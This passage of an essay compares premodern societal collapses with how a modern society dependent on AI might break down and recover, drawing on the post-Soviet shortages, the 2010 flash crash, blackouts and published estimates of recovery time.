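Rich countries supply much more food than their people need. The American food supply provides roughly 3,800 calories per person a day, including what people throw away, and an average person needs about 2,200. If distributors could deliver only 60 per cent of the normal amount, the supply would fall to about 2,280 calories per person, just enough if everyone got an equal share and wasted almost nothing. Without rationing, some people would go hungry because others hoarded food.

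Shared errors threaten crops more directly than a stoppage does. In 1970, most American maize carried the same genetic trait, which seed companies used because it made hybrids cheaper to produce. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, and the country lost about 15 per cent of its crop. If millions of farmers took advice from a few AI models, they could all end up planting the same vulnerable variety or spraying at the same wrong time.

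### What happened in Cuba, North Korea and Russia

Three industrial societies lost much of their fuel and fertiliser when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The losses were partial and not caused by AI, but they show how such shortages affect a population that mostly does not farm.

Cuba had been trading sugar to the Soviet bloc on very good terms for oil, grain and fertiliser. Its imports fell by about three-quarters within a few years. Manuel Franco and colleagues (2007) report that average food intake dropped from about 2,900 calories a day in the late 1980s to about 1,860 in 1993. Adults lost several kilograms, and more than 50,000 people suffered nerve damage, often affecting their eyesight, that doctors linked partly to poor diet. But there was no mass starvation. The government rationed food, farmers trained oxen to replace tractors, and city people grew vegetables on empty land.

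About three-quarters of Cubans lived in towns and cities. If they had all left, the countryside would have had to absorb roughly three people for every one already there. Most stayed, because the state could still bring them food, much of it from abroad.

North Korea also lost cheap Soviet oil, and China later began asking for payment in hard currency. North Korean farms had relied heavily on chemical fertiliser and electric irrigation pumps. Harvests were already falling when floods struck in 1995 and 1996. The state distribution system, which supplied most of the population, then broke down in much of the country. Estimates of deaths range from about 240,000 to more than 3 million, out of some 22 million people. Those based on census data tend towards the lower end.

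The difference between Cuba and North Korea was partly luck. Cuba is warm enough to grow food all year, while North Korea has long winters and little good farmland. Cubans had also been eating better to begin with. But politics mattered too. North Korea's government put the army and the capital first, restricted travel and was slow to ask for help. When aid came, it fed up to a third of the population. In both cases, other countries were still functioning and could sell or give them food.

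Russia is the best example of people feeding themselves. During the 1990s, its large farms cut their use of chemical fertiliser by about nine-tenths. The grain harvest fell from around 117 million tonnes in 1990 to 48 million in 1998, a year of severe drought. Russians also farmed less land and had far fewer cattle to feed, so fertiliser alone does not explain the drop. Meanwhile, households grew about 90 per cent of the country's potatoes and most of its vegetables, much of it on small plots outside the cities.

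These plots helped, but they could not have replaced the big farms. A typical garden plot covered 600 square metres. At a yield of 11 tonnes per hectare, a plot planted entirely with potatoes would produce 660 kilograms, or about 1,390 calories a day for a year. That is around two-thirds of what one person needs and less than a quarter of what a family of three needs. The families still ate bread, which came from large farms, mills and bakeries that had kept running.

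They were also better prepared than most city people today. Many had been tending their plots since Soviet times, so they had tools, seed potatoes and experience when the shortages came. An office worker in London or São Paulo who lost her usual food supply would have to find land, tools and seed, and then wait several months for the first harvest.

### When fertiliser cannot get through

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz reported in 2026 is a more recent case of a lost input. Countries around the Persian Gulf make large amounts of nitrogen fertiliser from their natural gas, and about a third of the world's traded urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, normally passes through the strait. Qatar also ships its liquefied gas through the strait, and factories in South Asia use some of it to make fertiliser.

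Even a complete closure would be a far smaller shock than the one Moersdorf and colleagues modelled. Countries export only about 30 per cent of the urea they produce, so a third of that trade is roughly a tenth of world production. Their first-year scenario removes nine-tenths of the world's nitrogen fertiliser. Yields should also fall proportionally less than fertiliser use, because the last kilogram applied to a well-fertilised field adds very little to the harvest.

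A fertiliser shortage would still affect some farmers more than others. When fertiliser is scarce, its price rises, and a large farm in France can pay more than a smallholder in Bangladesh, whose crop may need it more. A farmer who cannot buy urea at planting time has no less food at first, and learns how much of the crop has been lost only at harvest, months later.

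## How fast the breakdown comes

A modern power grid can go down in half a minute. Most premodern collapses were slow enough for people to look for other suppliers, plant different crops or move away. According to Davies, such crises lasted at least seventy years and often up to two centuries, and Kemp's dates for the Maya collapse span three centuries. Davies counts the eruption of 536 among the sudden shocks, but even then the Persian Empire survived for more than a century after it.

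### Slow regions and sudden endings

The length of a collapse depends partly on which start and end dates scholars choose. University College Cork's *What is societal collapse* puts the end of the Classic Maya period between 900 and 1000 CE, a span one third as long as Kemp's.

A region can also take much longer to collapse than any one place in it. *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (2025) uses the yearly layers of a stalagmite to date droughts to within six years. Chichén Itzá, Uxmal and other northern cities seem to have declined at different times relative to those droughts. If ten cities each take 20 years to fail, and a new one starts to fail every 15 years, the region takes 155 years to collapse.

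Dating methods can make a sudden event look even longer. Radiocarbon dating estimates the age of wood, seeds or bone from how much of a radioactive form of carbon they still contain. Laboratories sometimes quote an error as small as 30 years. According to *Multiple Sources of the European Neolithic*, that figure describes how accurately they measured the sample, and it often understates the uncertainty in the site's true age. Even if the error really were 30 years, single dates from each of twelve cities burned in the same summer would typically spread over about a century, and an archaeologist might mistake that for a hundred years of separate attacks. Scholars can also make the opposite mistake and shift the dates of unrelated events towards one well-dated drought or eruption. The tree-ring researcher Mike Baillie called the two errors "smear" and "suck in".

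Tree rings are more exact because they record single years. Manning and colleagues (2023), in *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, link a drought in those three years to the end of the Hittite state. But *Climate, peace, and conflict* (2025) dates the destruction and raiding around the eastern Mediterranean to the twelfth and eleventh centuries BCE, so the drought's date does not establish exactly when the cities burned.

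Some individual places did fall fast. Mayapan, in Yucatán, was a leading Maya city long after the Classic period. *Drought-Induced Civil Conflict Among the Ancient Maya* describes a mass grave beside one of its temple staircases, holding nine people, seven of them children. Radiocarbon dates for six of them fit a single massacre between 1440 and 1460, and historical accounts put the city's violent end in the same twenty years. At Pylos in Greece, the fire that destroyed the Mycenaean palace also baked the clerks' clay tablets. The tablets cover only the palace's last months and show that the clerks were still counting rowers and bronze shortly before the fire.

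A premodern collapse could be sudden for the people in one palace but slow for the surrounding region. Anyone who escaped Pylos or Mayapan could still reach communities that were functioning.

### What a slow decline allows

Imagine a village of 1,000 people that gradually loses half its food supply. If *L* is the share lost, *T* the time it takes and *r* the steady rate of loss, then:

(1 − *r*)ᵀ = 1 − *L*

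A village that loses half its food supply over 150 years loses about 0.5 per cent a year. In the first year, it has food for about five fewer people. If it normally has 40 births and 40 deaths a year, it can match that loss if births fall to 37 and two people move away. Through small changes like these, the population can halve over the 150 years without anyone starving.

Losing half the food supply over 30 days means losing about 2.3 per cent a day. The village is short of food for 23 people on the first day and for 500 by the end of the month. A fall in births would not help quickly enough, and 500 people would have trouble finding somewhere to go, so the villagers have to live on stored food. They need eight or nine days' worth to cover the shortfall during the month, and another half-day's worth for every day after that.

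The smooth curve makes past declines look more gradual than they were, because supplies fell in jumps. A failed harvest could take half a village's grain in one year. The Black Death killed Europeans at an average rate of about 12 per cent a year, though it reduced the demand for food as well as the number of farmers.

Premodern farmers prepared for sudden losses. Manning and colleagues write that traditional farming and storage around the Mediterranean were meant to get people through one bad year. Scarcity turned into famine when harvests failed two or more years in a row, as they may have in the Hittite drought.

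### Buffer time and repair time

A Hittite farmer's grain store had to last until the next good harvest. The same comparison works for any supply: people go short if the repair takes longer than their stocks last. How long stocks last depends on how much is still coming in:

buffer time = stock ÷ (daily use − daily supply)

Suppose a town has ten days' stock of food, and deliveries fall to 40 per cent of normal. If people eat as usual, they use up 0.6 of a day's stock every day, so the stock lasts about 17 days. If the town rations everyone to 70 per cent of normal, the stock lasts about 33 days. If the repair takes 25 days, the stock lasts until deliveries recover with rationing, but without it people spend the last eight days on 40 per cent of their normal food.

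Modern stocks are often small near the people who use them and much larger further up the supply chain. *When Trucks Stop, America Stops*, compiled by the American Trucking Associations, estimates that without deliveries, filling stations in the United States would start running dry after one or two days and food shortages would begin after about three. The group has an interest in showing how much people need lorries. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts world cereal stocks at about 30 per cent of a year's use, and members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks worth at least 90 days of their net imports.

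The buffer for medicines varies by patient. Many British patients collect 28 days' worth at a time, so on a random day they have two weeks' supply left on average, and a quarter of them have less than one week's.

| Supply | Near the user | Further back |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Treatment chemicals for 2 to 4 weeks | Rivers, reservoirs and groundwater |
| Food | About 3 days in shops | Nearly 4 months of cereals worldwide |
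| Fuel | 1 to 2 days at filling stations | At least 90 days of net oil imports |
| Medicines | About 2 weeks for a patient with 28-day prescriptions | An extra 6 weeks, which Britain asked suppliers to hold before Brexit |
| Cash | 2 to 3 days in cash machines | Central bank vaults |

The larger stocks are useful only if people can reach them and have the other supplies needed to use them. A waterworks with three weeks of chemicals stops after two days if it loses grid power and has only two days of fuel for its generator.

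Shortages begin when a repair takes longer than the stocks last, as happened with the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. Criminals attacked its business computers, and the company shut a pipeline that carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The pipe was undamaged, and the company restarted it after five days. By then, drivers had rushed to fill up, which drained stocks faster than normal sales would have. At the worst point, roughly two-thirds of the filling stations in North Carolina had no petrol.

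When some supplies run out, people can use substitutes that stock figures don't count. The Dutch central bank advises adults to keep €70 each in cash, enough for about three days if electronic payments fail. But when a strike closed most Irish banks for about six months in 1970, people kept paying by cheque even though the banks couldn't cash them. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good, which would be harder to do in a supermarket with self-service tills.

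### Three fast failures

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of bad news about European debt. At 2.32 pm, a fund manager's program began selling futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, and by 2.45 it had sold about 35,000 of them. Other traders were selling too, and some of the usual buyers had partly withdrawn. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the American market regulators the CFTC and SEC, reports that prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes. A few securities traded at one cent.

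At 28 seconds past 2.45 pm, the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, most of the disruption in shares was over by 3 pm. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments before, and the exchanges cancelled them. The recovery was quick because no equipment had broken and the exchanges could undo the worst of the damage by cancelling trades, whereas a hospital cannot undo a wrong dose that way.

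The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was even faster. According to the preliminary timeline from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, power plants in southern Spain began to disconnect at 12:32:57. Automatic controls cut off some customers to save the rest, but the whole system in mainland Spain and Portugal had collapsed within 27 seconds of the first disconnection.

A power station normally needs electricity to start, so operators had to rebuild the grid from the few plants that can start without it and from lines to other countries. France was supplying a Spanish substation within about ten minutes, and Morocco reconnected half an hour after the collapse. Portugal's two self-starting plants failed to start at first, and the second didn't start until 5.26 pm. Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by seven the next morning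 (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Most households still had food, and many had water, but some people died, including a family in Galicia poisoned by fumes from a generator.

New York's 1977 blackout came on more slowly. Corwin and Miles (1978), in *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout*, count 59 minutes between the first lightning strike and the complete shutdown, which left nine million people without power for up to 25 hours. Subway dispatchers noticed power surges and told drivers to wait at the nearest station, so only two trains were between stations when the power failed. The 1965 blackout had trapped thousands of passengers in tunnels. Spanish dispatchers could have done little in the 27 seconds they had.

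Several of New York's buffers did not work as planned. Hospitals had trouble starting their emergency generators, and rescue crews struggled to get fuel because the pumps ran on electricity. Looting and arson began the same night, long before anyone could have run out of food. Corwin and Miles record 1,037 fires, against about 350 on a normal day, along with 2,931 arrests and 436 injured police officers. These counts are lower than Kemp's. Looting and arson accounted for almost half of the costs they could identify, which came to at least $350 million. The 1965 blackout had lasted 12 hours with hardly any looting, so the state of the city probably mattered more than the loss of electricity alone. Stocks of food and fuel would not have prevented the looting and arson.

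| Failure | From first trouble to the worst point | Until most service was back | Until investigators explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | About 15 minutes | About 15 minutes more | Nearly 5 months |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 27 seconds | About 18 hours | Nearly 11 months |
| New York, 1977 | 59 minutes | 25 hours | About 5 months |

In all three cases, operators restored service long before investigators finished explaining the failure. ENTSO-E's expert panel did not publish its final report on the 2025 blackout until March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes a type of failure new to Europe, with many interacting causes, including power swings and poor voltage control. The operators could restart the grid without a full explanation because their instruments showed them at once whether it was stable.

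### Faster to fail and faster to mend

Modern systems can fail far faster than a premodern kingdom, but people often repair them far faster too. Iberia lost its electricity in 27 seconds and had it back within a day, while Greece went without writing for about four centuries after its palaces burned. A fast failure is not necessarily worse than a slow one, because a service that returns within an hour does less harm than one that fades over a year and never comes back.

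The comparison is not quite fair, though, because historians call an episode a collapse only if people failed to repair the damage. The Minoans rebuilt their palaces after several earthquakes, so those episodes don't appear on lists of collapses. The three modern cases are all recoveries too. It would be fairer to compare the Iberian blackout with a Minoan earthquake. The modern repair would still be faster, but by a much smaller margin.

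Modern repairs can also be slow. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the island's power company took about eleven months to reconnect the last customers. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months. Both Puerto Rico and Spain had outside help, but crews in Puerto Rico had to replace poles, lines and towers, while Spanish operators mostly had to restart equipment that still worked.

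### What would keep AI from coming back

Nobody has yet had to restart AI services that a country's hospitals or power grid could not run without. The best evidence comes from other technologies and gives some reason for optimism. A trained model is a file, so a company with a spare copy can load it onto other machines in hours. If an update causes the trouble, engineers can often restore the previous version.

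That works only if there are machines to load it onto. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down 709 public computer systems. Three weeks later, only about half were running again. The fire also destroyed an online drive holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' work, which had no outside backup. A fire at one AI data centre would matter little if others had the spare capacity to take over its work. Damage to many at once would be far more serious, because they would all need new chips and electrical equipment from the same few manufacturers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years in 2025.

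Repairs can also take a long time when the fault is in many places. CrowdStrike soon withdrew its faulty update, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time.

The people making the repair may need the system that has failed. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. It also disabled the tools that engineers normally used to find faults, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. An AI company whose engineers relied on its own model to diagnose faults could get stuck in the same way. It would need a way to make repairs without the model, just as the grid operators need their self-starting power stations.

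An unknown fault could be harder to deal with in AI than it was in the Iberian grid. Grid operators can see within seconds whether voltage and frequency are normal. But a model that has been recommending wrong doses for one kind of patient may keep doing so after a restart, while answering promptly and fluently. Engineers can't find the mistake by reading through a large model, as they might with an ordinary program, so they have to test it on many cases. Going back to an older version doesn't help if that version has the same error.

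Operators might then hesitate to restart a system even if it could run. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2019, after a flight-control program contributed to two crashes. Boeing had identified the program within weeks of the first crash, but the American regulator kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. Most passengers could fly on other aircraft in the meantime, but hospitals that depended on one suspect AI model might have no substitute, and would want it back long before anyone could show that it was safe.

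This makes buffers more valuable than the supplies they hold, because they also give people time to make repairs. A hospital that can work on paper for a month gives engineers a month to find the fault. If it can work that way for only two days, its managers must then choose between turning patients away and trusting a system that may still be faulty.

### Slow routes

Some breakdowns would build up about as slowly as premodern collapses did. Davies traces the fall of the Roman Republic back at least to the Gracchi, two reforming brothers killed about eighty years before Julius Caesar took power. He argues that the Republic's institutions had been decaying for so long that another ambitious general would have taken power if Caesar had not. Pressure had also been growing for about sixty years before the European famine that began in 1315. Both crises look sudden if one ignores the decades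 before them.

People could come to depend on AI just as slowly, without any system failing. Suppose a port never replaces the planners who can schedule ships by hand, and 3 per cent of them leave each year. After 23 years, about half would remain. Distributors might trim their stocks over the same years because AI forecasts make shortages rarer. Gradual disempowerment could also take decades. None of this would show up as an outage, and repairing the fault behind a later outage would not bring the planners back.

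Davies's minimum of seventy years is a fair guide to the pace of these changes, though they may happen faster. A working life lasts about forty years, so everyone who once did a job without AI could retire within that time.

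## What survivors would have to rebuild with

If a breakdown came after everyone who could do a job without AI had retired, survivors would have to relearn it from books, machines or one another. People who lived through premodern collapses had less to relearn. Greek villagers could still plough, weave and build houses after the palaces burned, because none of that work depended on a palace. Greece did lose writing, which had depended on the palaces.

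### Knowledge that no one person has

People in industrial societies know much less than premodern people did about how to make the things they depend on. Kemp writes in Aeon that they don't even know how a zip works, and that groups and institutions increasingly hold the knowledge that individuals once had. In an antibiotic factory, for example, one technician knows how to grow the mould, another how to purify the antibiotic, and a third how to repair the machine that presses the pills. If the factory closed and its staff scattered, none of them could make the pill alone, even if they all survived.

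Lewis Dartnell wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilisation from scratch. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that while he was writing it, low prices misled him about how easy things are to make. A supermarket can sell something for 99p only because of a vast industrial system that shoppers never see.

Libraries would preserve a great deal of knowledge. In a long draft on recovery written in 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide. She considers how they would fare in a nuclear war, which would destroy far more books than an AI failure. About 700,000 are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear alliance. Some 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of such a war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries.

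Survivors might still fail to use what they inherited. Rodriguez's most troubling example is concrete. By her account, people mostly could not build with it again until 1824, although the Pantheon had been standing in Rome all that time. She thinks books would prevent a repeat, but the Roman architect Vitruvius wrote down how to mix lime with volcanic ash, and medieval monks copied his work. Medieval builders must have lacked something other than the recipe, perhaps the right ash, the money or a reason to try.

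Books are also poor at teaching skills that people learn by watching and practising, such as surgery. Small groups lose these skills most easily. Rodriguez, following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, explains that most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher, so a skill lasts only if a few become better. Among 500 apprentices a few probably will, but in a village with only two, neither may.

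Dartnell complains that nobody has arranged the contents of libraries in steps. Survivors would need to know what to make first and what that would let them make next, but a steelmaking textbook explains how a modern steelworks operates and assumes the reader can buy electric motors and pure oxygen. With the right hint, survivors could skip centuries of trial and error. Dartnell made glass in a weekend from beach sand, seashells and soda ash. Someone who knew that germs cause disease could grind such glass into a lens and build a microscope to prove it. Dartnell thinks the Romans could have done the same if anyone had told them how.

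### A trained model as a store of knowledge

A large language model is much harder to preserve than a book, but it looks like a good answer to Dartnell's complaint. A survivor could tell it that she had a stream, a car alternator and some copper wire, and ask what to do first.

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can read them. To produce each word or part of a word, a computer has to do roughly two calculations for every weight it uses. A small model with 8 billion weights may therefore need about 16 billion calculations. A person who did one every second without sleeping would take about 500 years to get the first word. A saved copy of the model is useless without a working computer and electricity to run it.

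A model of that size takes up about 5 gigabytes when compressed and fits on a cheap memory stick, so millions of people could own copies. But memory sticks and hard disks can lose their contents within years or decades, so somebody would have to keep making new copies. Survivors would also be unlikely to have the best models, because many of those exist only on their makers' servers.

Electricity is not a great obstacle either. A laptop running a small model might use 100 watts, which a couple of solar panels could supply for most of the day.

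Computers would be the hardest part to replace. ASML, a Dutch company, sells all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors for those machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses the machines to make most of the world's advanced chips, in hundreds of steps that require extremely pure materials. Older kinds of chip are simpler, but they still need clean rooms, pure silicon and specialised chemicals. If this supply chain broke down for long, survivors would have to rely on the computers they already had.

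Those computers would wear out. If a million usable ones survived and half of those still working failed every ten years, about 31,000 would be left after fifty years and about 1,000 after a century. People could slow this loss, but not stop it, by taking parts from broken machines.

Even a few computers could help many people, though. A laptop that produces seven words a second would take about 43 seconds to write a 300-word answer, so it could give about 840 answers in a ten-hour day. If each person asked one question a month, one laptop could advise about 25,000 people, and the last thousand laptops could advise 25 million. In the early years, people could also have the models write manuals in Dartnell's step-by-step order and print them, so that the advice outlasted the machines.

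The models' advice would sometimes be wrong, and survivors would find it hard to tell when. A farmer could try a suggested fertiliser on a corner of her field first, but a nurse could not test a suggested dose without putting a patient at risk. Checking with a second model might not help, because it might repeat the first one's mistake. Models have learned mostly from text, so they would probably share many of the gaps in books. They might be least useful for work that only AI had done for decades, because few people would have written about how to do it by hand.

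An experiment could show how much an AI model would help survivors. Dartnell wanted to make a television series in which engineers and scientists would spend a year on a desert island with basic tools to see what they could build, but nobody made it. We would learn more by running a version that gave one team a library and the other a laptop with a model on it than by estimating how many questions a laptop can answer.

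### Metal, machines and fuel

Survivors of past collapses took building stone from old monuments. Modern ruins would be a much better source of materials. Miners have already taken most of the ores that were easy to reach, but Dartnell points out that the metal still exists. A skyscraper that had been rusting for a thousand years would be a very rich ore, and people could smelt it with seventeenth-century methods.

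Survivors would have plenty of steel. Rich countries have roughly ten tonnes of it per person in buildings, vehicles and machines. In 1850 Britain, then the world's largest iron producer, made a little over 100 kilograms of iron per person, so ten tonnes is more than eighty years' output at that rate. Melting scrap also takes much less energy than smelting ore.

Survivors could use some of the scrap as it was. Rodriguez's best example is the precision screw, which machine tools need and which took two or three centuries to perfect. With one long, accurate screw from an abandoned workshop, survivors could cut many more. During the Bosnian War, people built floating generators from car alternators and other parts. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. His success shows that the tools can be made, but he worked in a country full of shops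 and libraries, and hungry survivors might not find the time.

Fuel is a harder problem than metal, because burning it uses it up. Dartnell says that the easily accessible oil has gone, but a lot of coal remains near the surface in places such as China and Russia. Rodriguez adds the example of North Antelope Rochelle, an open-pit mine in the United States that produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, double what Britain produced in 1850. The mine uses enormous electric shovels and lorries, so survivors with picks would dig far more slowly, but they would not have to tunnel.

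Charcoal could replace some of the coal. A hectare of managed woodland might yield 5 tonnes of dry wood a year, enough for about 1.25 tonnes of charcoal. Matching the energy in Britain's 1850 coal would take about 45 million tonnes of charcoal from 36 million hectares of woodland, over one and a half times the area of Great Britain. Survivors could get by with less if they were few or had good rivers for hydroelectric power. Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Would It Be to Restart Civilization From Scratch?* gives Dartnell's verdict on industrialising without fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He thinks the best chance would be to burn wood for heat and use renewable sources for electricity.

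After a breakdown that began with AI, depleted fuel would matter only if industry stayed stopped for a long time. After a year, the oil wells and deep mines would still be there, along with the people who had worked in them. After fifty years without pumps, many of the mines would have flooded and the wells would need equipment that nobody made any more, so survivors would have to rely on whatever fuel was left near the surface.

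### Weapons and dangerous materials

Survivors would inherit weapons as well as tools. When Rome's western government fell, its soldiers' swords and spears could kill only people within reach. Kemp argues that modern weapons make collapse more dangerous. He gives the example of the Soviet Union, which had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell, and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials for making more.

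Kemp says not all of this has been contained. Diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 suggested someone had offered Egypt cheap nuclear materials, scientists and even weapons. He adds that Russian scientists recruited in the 1990s might have helped North Korea build its bomb. In 1994, police seized 363 grams of plutonium from smugglers at Munich airport and 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from smugglers in Prague.

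Most of the stockpile, however, stayed under government control. Russia took over the Soviet arsenal, and by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent Russia all the nuclear weapons left on their territory. The United States paid for much of the dismantling, and for better locks and fences, through the Nunn-Lugar programme. In 1994, an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Nobody is known to have built a bomb from stolen Soviet material.

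The Soviet case therefore supports Kemp's claim about the danger better than it supports a prediction of disaster. The conditions that helped it go well might also be missing after a worldwide breakdown. A government in Moscow took charge of the weapons within days, and a rich foreign country had the money and the motive to help. If guards in several nuclear states went unpaid at once, each government would have to keep its own weapons safe.

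Dangerous materials also last much longer than the machines that survivors would want. Many warheads need regular maintenance because they contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that half decays in about twelve years, but plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Used fuel from nuclear power stations is also dangerous because operators have to keep it under cooled water for years, and the pumps need electricity.

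### How long recovery might take

The few estimates of recovery time range from decades to tens of thousands of years, and they were made to answer different questions. Research on catastrophes has mostly neglected what happens to the survivors, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a 2013 paper by Timothy Maher and Seth Baum.

Jeffrey Ladish, who spent a few months studying collapse scenarios in 2019, is the most optimistic. He expects that even after an unprecedented number of deaths and the temporary loss of key technologies, the world would in most cases recover completely within decades or a couple of centuries. He thinks the main requirement is a state that can plan and coordinate, and he cites Germany and Japan after the Second World War. A reader objected that Germany lost only about 10 per cent of its people and Japan about 5 per cent, far fewer than in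 the catastrophes Ladish had in mind. Both countries also had American help. Ladish accepts that severe climate change or persistent diseases could hold recovery back.

Rodriguez deliberately starts from a much worse position, in which survivors have lost industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return quickly in a good climate, because several peoples invented it independently. The return of industry is harder to predict because industry began only once, in Britain. That might mean it needed rare luck, or equally that British methods spread before anyone else had time to invent their own. Some historians think Rome or Song China could have industrialised first.

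She assumes that if history were run again, people would take about 10,000 years on average to get from farming to industry. She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would make that transition with what the old world had left them.

| What would differ the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
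| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 2.7, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. Dividing 10,000 years by each produces her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. Assuming Britain's industrial revolution was very lucky, she starts from 90,000 years instead and gets 1,000 to 33,000.

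Most of that speed comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. If they made no difference, her best guess would be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. She also puts the chance that humanity would eventually recover at 97 to 99.99 per cent, assuming only natural extinction could prevent it. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong. She had come to think permanent stagnation was more likely, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming difficult for a very long time.

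Haydn Belfield, whose conversations with Rodriguez informed her draft, has a chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*.

Florian Jehn, who led the study of food trade after catastrophes, estimates recovery time from how long each stage of development took in the past. He allows about 2,000 years for the move from hunting and gathering to early farming, partly because the longest population decline in a set of archaeological studies lasted that long. He allows about 2,500 years for the next stage because complex pre-industrial societies typically took that long to develop in records of 23 regions. He bases his estimate of about 500 years for the last stage, to a modern developed country, on how the share of workers in farming fell. Jehn doubts that the first and last stages would necessarily happen again, so his figures describe a recovery under good conditions.

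| Estimate | Starting point | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish | Mass death and temporary loss of key technologies | Decades to about 200 years |
| Rodriguez, best guess | Hunting and gathering | 100 to 3,700 years |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic | Hunting and gathering | 1,000 to 33,000 years |
| Jehn, all stages | Hunting and gathering | 3,400 to 8,500 years |
| Jehn, last stage | Pre-industrial farming | About 500 years |

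Much of the disagreement is about where survivors would start. If an AI failure left fields, libraries and power stations standing, they would start far ahead of hunter-gatherers, so the 500 years of Jehn's last stage is a more reasonable upper guide than his total. Even that may be too long if some people still knew how to run modern industry. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in fifty years by using techniques already developed elsewhere. Jehn doesn't expect survivors of a global collapse to have that advantage, because no industrial country would be left to learn from. They might have part of it if their own engineers were still alive.

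### Whether the population would grow back

Rodriguez expects survivors to have many children and to be healthier than early farmers were. Two chapters in *Essays on Longtermism* give reasons to doubt that the population would grow back.

*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which began as a working paper (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023), compares three economic models of how many children people have. In the first, custom determines family size, so a population that falls by half stays half as large as it would have been. In the second, which follows Thomas Malthus, survivors have more land and other resources each, so their incomes rise and they have more children until the land is full again.

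In the third model, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, higher incomes help parents afford children, but higher wages also mean that parents give up more income when they spend time on them. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a summary of the chapter written by an AI model and skimmed by Alexandrie, reports a turning point when about 13 per cent of the population dies. The population partly recovers from a smaller loss, but after a larger one, the long-run loss is proportionally bigger than the original. Alexandrie and Eden treat that calculation only as an illustration. As Alexandrie summarises the result, only the Malthusian model clearly predicts recovery after an event that kills people but leaves their equipment intact.

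The outlook is worse if people and equipment disappear together. In these models, doubling both workers and capital (machines, buildings and so on) doubles output. Income per person therefore depends only on capital per person:

output per person = *f*(capital ÷ people)

If a war destroys half the population and half the capital, the amount of capital per person does not change. Wages stay the same, families have as many children as before, and the population never makes up the loss. But survivors might still have twice as much land each, in which case the Malthusian model would again predict recovery.

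A deadly stoppage of AI would probably leave most equipment intact, but survivors couldn't use some of it without AI.

The other chapter, *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023), is about low birth rates. It looks at 27 countries with good records where women's average number of children over a lifetime fell below 1.9. The average has not risen above two again in any of them. If the whole world settled at the American rate of 2020, 1.66 children per woman, births would drop from around 140 million a year to 20 million by about 2350, even without a catastrophe.

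Geruso and Spears doubt that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will reverse the decline, though some people expect this. They argue that family size is falling in high-fertility groups too, and that many of the children leave the group. They cite simulations in which such a group would need about seven centuries to change the world's population much.

Geruso and Spears draw their evidence from countries with schools, cities, pensions and contraception. It is weak evidence about survivors who had lost all of these and needed children to work on the farm. Geruso and Spears admit that nobody fully understands why birth rates fall, so nobody can be sure that the survivors' birth rates would rise again. Even with high birth rates, regrowth can be slow. England took more than two centuries to regain its pre-Black Death population, partly because plague kept coming back. After a milder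 breakdown that left most people in cities with their present habits, conditions would be closer to those in the countries that Geruso and Spears studied.

A small population could live well on scrap metal and old books, but it would struggle to rebuild the most complex industries. Geruso and Spears give specialisation, innovation and fixed costs as reasons larger populations tend to be richer. If a chip factory has a fixed cost of $20 billion, that is $2.50 per person in a world of 8 billion, but $250 per person in a world of 80 million, which would also have far fewer engineers to run the factory.

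## Which lessons from past collapses still hold

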